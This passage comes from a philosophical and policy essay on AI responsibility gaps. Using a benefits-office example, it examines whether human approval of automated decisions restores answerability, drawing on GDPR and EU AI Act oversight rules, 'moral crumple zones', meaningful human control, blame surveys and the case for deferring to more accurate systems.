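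It gives more guidance where people are likely to do wrong often, perhaps because they are overworked or poorly informed. Even there, a benefits office could first give its caseworkers more time and better files, which would help claimants too.

### Gaps that do little harm

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that gaps need not worry us much, though he does not say that they are good. Like Köhler, he thinks that an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to reduce the risks is to blame if it injures someone. Königs concludes that a gap can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious, and complains that those who worry about gaps have not specified which cases those are.

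Königs rejects the common worry that people will stop taking care if nobody can be blamed. He argues that anyone who stops taking care is to blame and could fairly be punished or made to pay. This is right in principle, but the threat of these penalties encourages care only if others can tell carelessness from bad luck. Königs admits that it is hard to say how much care a new technology requires. A supplier who expects nobody to prove negligence has less reason to be careful, even if there is no responsibility gap in Königs's sense.

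Königs also rejects Sparrow's argument that it is disrespectful to kill enemies when nobody is responsible for their deaths. He thinks saving even one life matters more than expressing respect, and that a government could show respect in other ways, such as building monuments to the dead. But a monument would not give their relatives the reasons Sparrow thinks they are entitled to.

Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, argues that Königs's position is inconsistent. Nobody who understands the word "calamity" can say that a calamity has occurred but is not a problem, and Champagne thinks the same is true of "responsibility gap". He says the contradiction would be obvious if Matthias had called the gap "the responsibility problem". Königs had anticipated this objection, and would say that there are no gaps if the definition requires a gap to be a problem. Champagne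 says he would count that as progress.

By that point they are disagreeing about a label, and which of them is right makes no difference to a refused claimant's situation. Veluwenkamp also argues that the current concept of a responsibility gap is defective. If so, appeals to the term's meaning are weak too.

Champagne's more substantial argument is about control. He thinks that once a truly autonomous robot is released, its actions no longer have the causal link to its makers that blame requires, so how careful they were doesn't affect whether they are to blame. The argument is about robots with something like free will, which he says nobody has yet built. But releasing even such a robot would be part of the cause of what it did. Champagne himself wants companies to accept responsibility publicly before they release these robots, which is easier to justify if the release contributes to the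 harm.

He also presents Königs as more dismissive than Königs is. Königs claims only "cautious optimism", says that he has considered just two worries, and invites others to find more. The claim to an explanation is a good candidate for another worry. Königs defines responsibility as being open to justified blame or praise, so he could be right that gaps in blame are harmless, and a gap in answerability could still matter.

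Champagne also criticizes a 2023 dissertation by Huzeyfe Demirtas, which compares deploying AI to shooting an arrow into a war zone. If a soldier took all reasonable precautions and the arrow still killed someone, she is not responsible for the death. Demirtas thinks the same is true if a drone mistakes a civilian for a threat, and that such cases give no reason against developing or using AI. Champagne replies that an arrow can only go astray, whereas an autonomous weapon can decide to kill the wrong person while working normally.

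The arrow is a fair comparison for a drone that misidentifies someone, because that is a mistake of fact. But suppose the drone correctly identifies an enemy commander standing beside three civilians, and fires because its training led it to treat three civilian deaths as an acceptable tradeoff. It has not gone astray as an arrow does. The civilians' families could reasonably ask why three deaths were acceptable, and the soldier could not answer them by pointing to precautions against misidentification.

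Responsibility gaps can be harmful even if, as *Uncovering the gap* argues, they reduce to problems older than AI. Before AI, it was already bad for people when large organisations left them without an explanation.

### What the person harmed is owed

Danaher and Munch et al. focus mainly on how responsibility burdens the person who bears it. If they are right, responsibility can be a reason to hand some value judgments to machines, even when people would judge just as well. Anyone assessing premise 5, that answerability is worth its drawbacks, would then have to count the guilt, unfair blame and wrongdoing that fall on those who decide, as well as any worse decisions.

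The people harmed can also lose out when nobody is responsible, and an insurance fund makes up for only some of what they lose. Suppose the machine saves the 50-year-old and the older patient's daughter asks why. She may accept that the choice was tragic and that nobody deserves blame, but still want to know whether her father's age counted against him and how much. Danaher has good reasons to protect the doctor from blame and punishment, but they are weaker reasons for leaving the daughter without an explanation, since a doctor can explain a painful choice without accepting that she did wrong.

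Someone other than the doctor could also give the explanation. A hospital committee could decide in advance how much age and the chance of survival should count, publish its reasons, and have staff follow the rule. The doctor would not have to choose between two people in front of her, and the daughter could question the committee. Its members would bear some of the burden, but probably less than the doctor would have, because they would be choosing a rule rather than condemning a particular patient. If two patients were equal under the rule, the hospital could draw lots, and no one would have a preference to explain.

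## Whether human approval restores responsibility

A hospital committee that decides in advance how much age should count has to think about the question. Many organisations require less thought. They let a system recommend a decision, ask an employee to approve it, and treat her as responsible.

Premise 4 is that someone is answerable whenever a human makes or approves a value judgment. This is plausible when people make the judgment themselves, but less clear when they only approve it, because a person can approve a refusal in ten seconds without knowing what it depended on. Suppose the benefits office keeps the system that pays when the probability that a claimant qualifies exceeds 1/4, but now requires a caseworker to confirm each result. A claimant's probability is 0.2, so the screen shows "refuse", the caseworker clicks to confirm, and the letter goes out under the caseworker's name.

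### Laws that require a person

Since 25 May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, has given people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). The right covers only decisions that have legal effects or affect someone to a similar degree, and it has wide exceptions. An organisation may fully automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person request human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

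Whether the article applies depends largely on what "solely" means. If one click by a caseworker were enough to exempt a decision, any office could avoid the article with a few seconds' work per claim.

The United Kingdom's version of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it (Articles 22A to 22D). Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone. A minister can also make regulations that define which cases count as meaningful involvement, so a future minister could decide that a click of approval is enough.

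The same reform allows more automation than before. An organisation can usually automate a decision completely if it doesn't use sensitive data, such as health records, provided the organisation informs people and lets them object, contest the result and obtain human intervention. On 28 January 2026 only the power to make regulations was in force.

The EU may amend its version too. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of a plan to simplify digital rules. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights campaign group EDRi, found that a draft from the member states appeared to have dropped them. In *Digital rulebook* (2026), the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced on 21 October that it had agreed a negotiating position on the wider plan. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position,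 so the existing Article 22 still applies.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including those that assess who qualifies for essential public benefits or screen job applicants. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must enable overseers to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, override that output in any particular case, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Whoever uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page.

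Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready in time. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) therefore postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Types of system already on the market by the relevant date are exempt as long as their design does not change significantly. If a supplier sells its recruitment software before December 2027 and never redesigns it, a company could use it for years without these rules applying.

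Article 14 aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An overseer who notices that the system refuses everyone with a foreign address serves that aim even if she could never explain its ordinary refusals. Article 86 separately gives many people affected by high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision. The office could meet both requirements by telling the claimant that the system estimated her chance of qualifying and that a trained caseworker confirmed the result. She would still not know why the office treated a wrongful refusal as only 3 times as bad as a wrongful payment, and perhaps nobody at the office would know either.

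The strictest requirement in Article 14 covers systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, asylum and border control if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Suppose each checker misses 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 9%. But if they look at the same blurred photograph and know what the system concluded, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the figure could be close to 30%. The second check may then prevent few mistakes, even though it adds another person who can be questioned about them.

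### What a reviewer can answer for

What the caseworker can explain to a claimant depends on the information and authority she had when she confirmed the refusal.

| What the caseworker has | What she can explain |
|---|---|
| Only the word "refuse" | Why she relied on the system |
| The word "refuse", the claimant's file and time to read it | Whether the facts in the file are right |
| The file and the probability of 0.2, with power to decide | Why she thought 0.2 was too low to pay |
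| The file, the probability, the office's weight and its reasons, with power to make exceptions | Why the office refuses at 0.2 and why this claimant was not an exception |

The caseworker may find a supposedly missing payslip by reading the file, but she will learn nothing there about the weight of 3. She could carefully check every fact, confirm a refusal she had no reason to question, and still be unable to explain why the claimant did not get the benefit of the doubt.

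Showing the official the probability that a claimant is eligible makes more difference. If that probability is 0.2 and she thinks a wrongful refusal is 5 times as bad as a wrongful payment, she should pay, because her weighting favors payment whenever the probability is above 1/6. She has then made the value judgment herself. The office would still have to choose a single weight for all cases if it wanted to treat claimants alike.

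Reviewers also need time. A caseworker who confirms 240 decisions in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. Spending 20 minutes on each file would require ten times as many caseworkers, and the office would lose much of the saving that made the system attractive. Reviewers may also have the power to override decisions but be discouraged from using it. If managers require a written justification for every override but never for a confirmation, confirming is easier.

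An office cannot judge whether its reviewers are useful by how often they disagree with the system. Suppose the system recommends 1,000 refusals and 50 of them are wrong. One caseworker reverses 30, of which 20 were wrong refusals. Another reverses 30 at random, of which on average only 1.5 were wrong. Both override 3% of the recommendations, but the first corrects 40% of the mistakes and the second, on average, 3%. The office could tell them apart by slipping in files whose right answer it already knows.

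This kind of check becomes more important as systems improve. People trust an automated system more when it works well, and the more they trust it, the less likely they are to notice when it fails. A caseworker who reviews 40 recommendations a day will see about two mistakes a day if 5% are wrong, but only one a week if 0.5% are wrong. After months of correct recommendations, she may have stopped expecting to find mistakes.

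### The nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an arrangement in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system that person barely controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs some of the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the person who takes the blame protects the system and the organisation behind it.

The caseworker with two minutes per file could easily end up in this position. Her name and her colleagues' names are on the refusal letters. If a newspaper reports that the office wrongly refused 300 people, the office can truthfully say that a trained member of staff confirmed each refusal. The manager decided how many files each caseworker reviewed, and the supplier decided what the screen showed, but neither is named in the letters.

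Rubel and colleagues describe organisations that hide their responsibility behind a machine. An organisation can also hide it behind an employee, and a rule requiring human approval can make this easier because it guarantees that there will always be an employee to blame. Sparrow had a similar worry about commanding officers, but it applies more strongly to a junior caseworker, who did not choose the system and has less power to refuse to use it.

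But a person blamed for what a machine did sometimes deserves it. The Tesla driver who was looking at his phone when his car killed a motorcyclist could have watched the road, and he knew that he was supposed to. Unlike the caseworker, he had a task that an ordinary person could perform. If the office gave her a full file and 20 minutes, and she spent the time on her phone, it would be fair to blame her too, though the manager might still have to answer for the weight.

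### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have proposed a stricter standard, meaningful human control, under which a person's presence is not enough. The idea became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) applied it to cars in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, after a five-year project at Delft University of Technology that involved philosophers, psychologists and traffic engineers.

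They build on an earlier account by Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, which has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for its effects. She also needs practical skill, and the designers should fit the system to its users' abilities.

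Cars show why the tracing condition matters. Driving automation is classified from level 0 to level 5. Up to level 2, the human is still driving and must constantly supervise the car. At level 3, the car drives itself but can ask the human to take over, which it no longer expects from level 4 on. A level 3 driver is present and may be legally liable, but if the car asks her to take over in heavy rain and she has never learned how it behaves there, she may be unable to steer it safely. Santoni de Sio and colleagues observe that people who supervise intelligent systems can lose track of their own role, partly because the systems decide quickly and process so much information. These people remain "in the loop" but cannot influence what happens.

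People can have meaningful control over a machine without operating it or approving each decision. For a self-driving car, the relevant people can include traffic authorities and policymakers. In the benefits office, suppose the legislature used to treat a wrongful refusal as 3 times as bad as a wrongful payment, and now decides it is 5 times as bad. A system that tracks the legislature's reasons would lower its threshold from 1/4 to 1/6 and start paying claimants whose probability of eligibility is 0.2. A system trained on old files would go on refusing them until someone noticed and retrained it. A caseworker who confirms whatever appears on her screen would not correct this.

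The tracking condition also excludes lucky matches, such as a ranking that happens to fit Susan's values but would stay the same if they changed.

The account is more useful for detecting that nobody is in control than for choosing who should be, because its conditions do not specify whose reasons are relevant. Claimants, taxpayers, caseworkers and ministers may disagree about how bad a wrongful refusal is, and a system cannot track all their reasons. Somebody first has to decide whose view counts, which is partly a question about political authority.

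Separate people can also satisfy the two conditions. The system might follow the legislature's reasons while the only person who understands it is an engineer at the supplier. She could explain the threshold but would have no authority to change it, and the legislators could defend the weight without knowing whether the system applied it. A refused claimant would need to question both the engineer and the legislators. Santoni de Sio and colleagues turn the tracing condition into a table that engineers can use to find where a design lacks a suitable person, which would at least reveal this problem before the system went into use.

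If this account is right, premise 4 overstates what human approval achieves. The office could lack meaningful control even with the caseworker's approval, while a fully automated system with a published weight and a knowledgeable official in charge might come close to providing it.

### An overseer without influence

A recent preprint, Tibebu and Shemtaga's *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), tries to prove mathematically that some combinations of people and AI agents cannot have a proper allocation of responsibility. It sets four requirements for dividing up responsibility for an outcome:

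- only participants who causally affected the outcome get a share
- nobody's share exceeds what they were able to foresee
- at least one participant gets a share large enough to matter
- the shares add up to the whole

The proof concerns arrangements in which people and AI agents influence each other in a feedback loop. In one example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, a physician reviews the recommendation, and her response goes back to the diagnostic model. Tibebu and Shemtaga score each AI agent by multiplying how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The diagnostic model scores 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255, and the treatment model scores 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175.

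Each participant can bear at most 1 minus the lowest score. Here the limit is 1 − 0.175 = 0.825, so three participants could together bear up to 2.475, which is more than enough to cover all the responsibility. If the lowest score rose to 0.7, each could bear at most 0.3 and the three together at most 0.9, so a tenth of the responsibility would belong to no one. In general, a loop of *n* participants leaves some responsibility unassigned when the lowest score exceeds 1 − 1/*n*, which is 2/3 for a loop of three.

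Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that extra audits or oversight boards cannot close the responsibility gap unless they also make the agents less autonomous. An organisation could still make the shares of responsibility add up to the whole by naming a human overseer and assigning her whatever is left over. But if she had no effect on the outcome, this violates the requirements about causation and foresight, and it makes her a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system she did not control.

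Under the theorem, a valid allocation of responsibility always exists when human review involves no loop, however autonomous the AI systems are. In one such example, 20 elected officials and staff check the work of four AI systems that do not adapt to their responses. This result does not establish premise 4, which requires some responsibility to go to a person, because the theorem also allows AI systems to receive a share. If the caseworker would have confirmed any result, she did not affect the outcome and would receive no share under the model. A valid allocation could then place all the responsibility on the system and its other influences, leaving no human who can answer for the refusal.

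The figures are also difficult to interpret outside the model because there is no established way to measure how independent a hospital system's beliefs are from a physician's. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the model on 3,000 randomly generated arrangements, and they acknowledge that these tests check only whether the mathematics is consistent. The most useful practical lesson is to ask whether the outcome would have been different without the reviewer, which does not depend on the exact threshold. If the outcome would always have been the same, her approval adds her name to the decision without affecting it.

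### Whom people hold responsible

Experiments can help answer the separate question of how people actually assign responsibility. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, adapted Sparrow's example of the surrendering soldiers for an online study in the United States, Japan and Germany. They recruited 398 people and excluded those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or were not native speakers of the language used, leaving 307 participants (103 Americans, 87 Japanese and 117 Germans).

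Participants read about a war in which General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. Some were told that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the others that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths.

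People thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions, but they divided moral responsibility differently. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. By convention, a difference of about 0.5 is called medium and one of about 0.8 is called large.

| Country | Robot pilot compared with human pilot | General who sent a robot compared with general who sent a human |
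|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.62 lower | 0.58 higher |
| Japan | 0.80 lower | 0.70 higher |
| Germany | 1.22 lower | 0.73 higher |

Participants held the robot less responsible than the human pilot, but they did not find the idea of a responsible robot absurd. Its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not clearly different from it in Japan. Participants held the general more responsible when he had sent the robot, and in the United States and Germany his average was clearly above the midpoint only in that case. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of the pilot (human or robot) and the general, they found no significant difference between the two versions, which suggests that some of the responsibility shifted to the general when the pilot was a robot. Not all of it did, since the general who sent the robot was still rated less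 responsible than the human pilot.

Kneer and Christen take this as support for Danaher's idea of a retribution gap. The support is indirect because they asked about responsibility, not whether anyone should suffer for what happened. A person might rate the general's responsibility at 6 and still see no point in punishing him.

They also write that people partly excuse those higher in the chain of command who work with an autonomous system instead of a human. But in their own ratings, the general was held more responsible when he sent the robot. The ratings better support their comparison of the general with the human pilot, who got more of the responsibility than he did.

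According to Kneer and Christen, *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, found that superiors could evade punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person. They describe this as consistent with their own results. But for someone choosing between a human subordinate and a machine, the two studies seem to conflict, because participants in Kneer and Christen's study held the general more responsible when he used the machine. One possible reason is that the studies measured different things, since people may rate a superior as more responsible and still punish him less. The severity of the harm may also matter, because the general's case, a massacre of surrendering soldiers, is extreme.

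Other research that Kneer and Christen review is also mixed. Daniel Shank and Alyssa DeSanti used real examples of AI systems that broke moral norms, and found that people judged the systems less harshly than humans who did the same. Several other studies found that people blame artificial agents as much as humans, or more. Kneer and Christen add that the three countries they studied are all rich, industrialised and democratic, so the agreement among them may not hold elsewhere.

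People in the study may have blamed the robot because they imagined that it had malicious intentions. They may also have accepted the story's premise that the system could make its own decisions, without believing that any real machine can. If the supplier of a benefits office's software describes it as an intelligent agent that "decides" claims, claimants may blame the software for a refusal caused by the supplier's settings. Kneer and Christen share Danaher's worry that people could exploit this tendency to blame machines.

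### Who deserves the blame

Ratings like these show how people assign blame, but they cannot settle who deserves it. Most philosophers think it is a mistake to hold EMEX2 morally responsible, and they would still think so if every participant had given it a 7. People who believe in responsibility gaps and people who deny them can both accept all the figures. Sparrow can say that participants blamed the general unfairly, and Köhler can say that they blamed him fairly because he sent out a dangerous machine. Which of them is correct depends on what the general could foresee and control, which the survey did not investigate.

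*Responsibility Gaps* proposes that a gap depends partly on how much responsibility people feel someone should bear. If so, the ratings are more directly relevant to the debate, because surveys can measure that feeling. The answer to how much responsibility someone can properly be assigned still has to come from argument.

Surveys can also show whether an arrangement is likely to produce injustice. If observers blame whoever is nearest, an office that puts junior staff in that position exposes them to unfair treatment, whichever theory of responsibility is right. Kneer and Christen raise the opposite danger, that people might grow used to harm for which nobody answers and stop wanting to hold anyone responsible, even when somebody had been careless. A lack of public anger would then not be evidence that the office had behaved well.

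Their experiment does not test human approval, because the general sent the aircraft but did not approve the bombing. Another version could add an operator who has ten seconds to accept or reject the robot's recommendation. If participants then moved responsibility from the general to her, that would be evidence that human approval can create a moral crumple zone. Whether this was fair to her would still depend on what the screen showed her, whether ten seconds was long enough to understand it, and what would have happened to her if she had refused.

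## Whether the argument survives when AI judges better

A person with ten seconds to check a machine's recommendation may well judge worse than the machine, and might still do so with an hour. Premise 5 is that having someone answerable is worth accepting worse decisions. How plausible this is depends on what the machine does better.

An AI system might be more accurate about facts, such as whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit. It might be better at predicting what people would judge, such as how much weight a panel of citizens would give to a wrongful refusal after a weekend of discussion. Or it might be better at judging what is right, and so choose a weight closer to the one the office ought to use. A system can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it could correctly predict the verdict of a panel that was wrong, or identify every eligible applicant without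 any view about how much a mistake matters.

### Fewer mistakes about the facts

Suppose 10,000 people apply to the benefits office and 8,000 qualify. Caseworkers get 6% of applications wrong and the system gets 2% wrong.

| | Caseworkers | System |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused, of the 8,000 who qualify | 480 | 160 |
| Wrongly paid, of the 2,000 who do not | 120 | 40 |

If the office keeps the caseworkers so that someone can answer for each refusal, 320 more people lose money they are owed.

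The worry about blame weakens most when AI judges better, because there are fewer mistakes to blame anyone for. Some purposes of blame are also easier to achieve without it. Gogoshin describes Daniel Dennett's view that societies punish people mainly to keep wrongdoing down. A system that makes a third as many mistakes reduces harm more directly than the threat of a reprimand would. Other purposes are harder to achieve without blame. Gogoshin also describes Victoria McGeer's theory that people use praise and blame to work out what they owe each other as circumstances change. An angry letter might show the office that its rule about lodgers is unfair, but only if somebody reads the letter and can change the rule.

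The wish for an explanation is harder to compare with 320 wrongful refusals, but we can work out how much an explanation would have to be worth. The caseworkers refuse 2,360 people, 480 wrongly and 1,880 rightly. Suppose they can give each of these people a proper explanation, and nobody the system refuses can get one. The explanations then make up for the 320 extra wrongful refusals only if each is worth at least 320 ÷ 2,360, or about 14%, of the harm a wrongful refusal does. If a wrongful refusal costs someone £700, that is about £95. Some refused applicants might value an explanation that highly, but many people who are short of rent would rather have the £95.

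If only one refused applicant in ten asks for an explanation, each of the 236 explanations would have to be worth about 1.36, which is more than the harm of a wrongful refusal. Kiener could reply that being able to insist on an explanation is valuable even to people who never do. That seems true, but it's hard to believe that an unused right is worth as much as an explanation.

The calculation also assumes that no one can explain the system's refusals. That is false if people chose the weight it uses and can defend it.

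### The standard behind the count

Both error rates depend on a definition of who qualifies. The law might pay people who live alone, but somebody has to decide whether a woman lives alone if her adult son stays three nights a week. Suppose that 600 of the 8,000 are in her position, and that the team checking the files counts them as living alone. The system refuses only 20 of them, while the caseworkers refuse 400. The table shows how the count changes if the team decides that they don't live alone.

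| | Caseworkers | System |
|---|---|---|
| **The 600 live alone** | | |
| Wrongful refusals | 480 | 160 |
| Wrongful payments | 120 | 40 |
| **The 600 do not live alone** | | |
| Wrongful refusals | 80 | 140 |
| Wrongful payments | 320 | 620 |

On the second reading, the caseworkers make fewer mistakes of both kinds, although no decision has changed. So the claim that the system is three times as accurate already contains a judgment about what living alone means, and an applicant can reasonably ask who made that judgment and why. Nobody can answer her by citing the accuracy figures, because they depend on that judgment.

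Better prediction makes the weight matter less in a benefits office, but not in every decision. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) studies choices between two patients who differ in age, drinking before diagnosis and number of dependants. Even if a system could predict exactly how long each patient would live with the kidney, somebody would still have to decide whether having dependants should count.

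### Whether refusing the machine wrongs people

*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) conflicts directly with premise 5. It holds that doctors are obliged to defer to machines whenever this gives patients better outcomes than people would achieve at the same task.

A wrongly refused applicant could similarly complain that the office knew of a method that would have exposed her to a third of the risk, and rejected it so that somebody could explain the refusal to her. She cannot prove that the system would have paid her, but she can object to the extra risk. The person who decided to keep the caseworkers has to answer for that decision, which is also a value judgment.

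Sparrow resists this kind of comparison in war. If a soldier negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants, it is no defence that other soldiers kill three. Sparrow suggests that the right standard for protecting innocent people may be perfection, even though armies seldom meet it. That standard is persuasive for deliberate and negligent wrongs, which people can avoid. But caseworkers with incomplete files will make some mistakes however careful they are, so a standard of perfection would rule out human caseworkers as well.

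Simpson and Müller compare a new risk with the one it replaces. In their example, a council builds a dam above a valley that often floods. The villagers now face the danger that the dam will burst, but they are still better off if this is less likely to drown them than the floods were.

The comparison has to hold for each person, and the office can sometimes arrange this. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 1% of the 7,000 eligible applicants with a settled address (70 people) and 9% of the 1,000 who have recently moved (90 people). The recent movers would be better off with caseworkers, who wrongly refuse 6%. If the office sends their files to caseworkers and the rest to the system, it wrongly refuses 60 + 70 = 130 people. That is fewer than either would wrongly refuse alone, and nobody's risk of wrongful refusal goes up.

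An office might ask applicants whether they would rather be judged by a caseworker or a machine. Sparrow doubts that such preferences can justify much in war. Civilians may prefer autonomous weapons to badly trained and possibly racist young soldiers, but he thinks their consent is in effect coerced, because the army is threatening them with something worse. A benefits office threatens nobody, but it does decide how long its caseworkers spend on each file. If more time would cut their error rate to 3%, keeping them would lead to 80 more wrongful refusals than using the machine, instead of 320. An office that rushes its caseworkers and then asks applicants to choose is therefore responsible for part of the machine's advantage.

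*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) provides some evidence about applicants' preferences, from surveys of 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In two of its three studies, participants used a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI) to choose between public servants and AI programs that were usually faster but wrongly refused more people.

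The British study had 1,462 participants, about half of whom claimed Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as the public servants, the average answer was 45.4, a slight preference for people. In both countries claimants were on average about 6 points less willing than others to accept the AI. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants were, even when Dong and colleagues paid them for accurate guesses. Officials who have never claimed a benefit may therefore be poor judges of what claimants would accept.

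Some British participants also learned that a refused claimant could ask for redress. They believed this, but it did not significantly change their preferences. If people preferred a human mainly because they wanted someone to complain to, one would expect this information to have had some effect. But the study was about speed and accuracy, and did not ask people why they preferred a human.

None of the programs was more accurate than the public servants, so the results do not show whether claimants would choose a person with a 6% risk over a program with a 2% risk. Their slight preference for people might disappear if the difference were that large. In the third study, Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants cared almost as much as non-claimants about accuracy but only about half as much about speed, which suggests that a more accurate system would appeal to them more than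 a faster one.

### Predicting what people would judge

A system with the second ability would give the office the weight people would choose. Current language models may not have this ability. *Who Gets the Kidney?* compared language models with people who had faced the same choices in earlier studies, and found systematic differences. Newer models may match people more closely.

Even a perfect forecast of people's judgments doesn't settle whose judgments to forecast. Suppose a fifth of citizens have claimed benefits and think a wrongful refusal is 8 times as bad as a wrongful payment, and the rest think it is 3 times as bad. The average across all citizens is 4, but a panel with equal numbers from each group would average 5.5, and somebody has to choose which average to use. Dong and colleagues warn that using aggregate data to set up a welfare system could misalign it with the people it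 affects most.

A forecast also doesn't give reasons. A panel that met and settled on 5.5 could tell a refused applicant what persuaded it. If the panel never met, the office can say only that people like its members would probably have chosen 5.5. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, cites the philosopher John Harris, who objected to using surveys to decide whom self-driving cars should spare, pointing out that a preference does not become moral because millions of people share it.

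Susienka also draws on the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who thinks that in a free society any statement of what the law requires raises the question of whether people should follow it. Suppose a system correctly predicts that judges would refuse the woman whose son stays three nights a week. She gets the same result if the system decides her case, but a judge who has to refuse her in person might conclude that the rule is unfair and say so. If nobody applies the rule any more, fewer people will notice that it needs changing.

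A minister could use the forecast as evidence, as ministers use opinion polls, and then adopt the 5.5 and defend it. The minister would then be responsible for the judgment. The forecast would have helped, especially if it corrected the minister's mistaken idea of what claimants want.

### Judging what is right

Suppose the right weight is 5, officials would choose 3, and the system chooses 5. Then we can no longer argue that people should choose the weight because they will choose it well.

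The office would still have to know that the system judges better. Checking a sample of files would not show this, so the office would need other evidence. For example, if officials had rejected the system's advice on ten earlier questions and, after more thought or experience, come to agree with it on nine, they would have good reason to take its next suggestion seriously. This evidence would be weaker than an error rate, because the officials might have changed their minds for bad reasons.

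An AI's skill at arguing is a bad reason to think it judges better. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports an experiment with 18 moral dilemmas, in which an AI's bare recommendation changed people's judgments less than other influences did. When the AI gave reasons, it influenced people about as much as social pressure from other people did. The reasons might have been good, in which case it was sensible to be moved by them, but the amount of influence doesn't show how good they were.

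If the officials understand the system's argument for 5 and accept it, the judgment is theirs, and they can defend it to an applicant who raises an objection the system never mentioned. If they adopt 5 only because the system is usually right, they can explain why they trusted it but not why 5 is better than 3. Walton holds that the standards behind a decision need an author, and that with present systems the author must be a person or an institution. A sufficiently capable future system might take on that role, but the standards would still need an author. On this view, judging better does not by itself make a system answerable.

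Susienka's objection would apply even if the system were right every time. She argues that someone has to bear the moral weight of a decision that can change a person's life. A defendant or a patient is owed a decision made by somebody who appreciates what it will mean for that person. A system can only draw inferences from data about people who resemble them in certain ways. She thinks that leaving such decisions to AI denies the people affected recognition as moral equals, and that the people who stop making the decisions also lose something.

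This is more convincing for a judge passing sentence than for a caseworker with two minutes per file, who may bear very little of the decision's moral weight. Caseworkers also generalise from the applicants they remember. One way of taking an applicant seriously is to make sure she gets what she is owed, so it would be odd to tell any of the 320 people that the office had shown them more respect by refusing them.

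Susienka concedes that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI judge and should perhaps be allowed one. She defends a right to a human decision in some cases, and people can usually waive a right. If 30% of the eligible applicants asked for a caseworker, the office would wrongly refuse 144 of those 2,400 people and 112 of the other 5,600. That is 256 in total, 96 more than if the system decided every case, but the extra risk would fall only on people who had chosen it. The office would have to tell them that a caseworker was three times as likely as the system to refuse them wrongly.

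### What the supervisor of a better system can know

A supervisor needs a reason to approve or overrule a system, and the better the system is, the harder it is to find one. Suppose a caseworker rereads every file the system refuses and overrules the system whenever she would have paid. She misjudges 6% of files, as before, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. A wrongful refusal is 5 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

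| System's error rate | Wrongful refusals she reverses | Correct refusals she reverses | Harm prevented | Harm caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 of 160 | 118 of 1,960 | 750 | 118 |
| 0.2% | 15 of 16 | 120 of 1,996 | 75 | 120 |

The caseworker does a great deal of good with the first system, although she makes three times as many mistakes as it does. With the second, she does more harm than good with the same skill, because there is little left for her to correct. She cannot tell from a single file whether she has found one of the 15 or one of the 120. Even the first row is optimistic, since a missing payslip that misled the system might mislead her too.

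Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, discusses what people should do in her position. One view, which Linda Zagzebski developed for human experts, is that the verdict of a more reliable authority should replace a person's own reasons, because weighing the two together risks lowering her accuracy. Lange rejects this view for AI. A user should normally defer to a system with a proven record, but should hold back or think again in four situations:

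- the question lies outside the area where people have tested the system
- there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same mistake
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees
- the user has information that the system plausibly did not consider

The last reason is the most useful to a caseworker. An applicant might mention by phone that her son moved out last week, while the file still lists him at her address. If the office starts giving the system transcripts of its calls, the caseworker loses this reason too. Lange thinks few current systems meet the conditions for this kind of deference, so for now supervisors will often have grounds not to defer.

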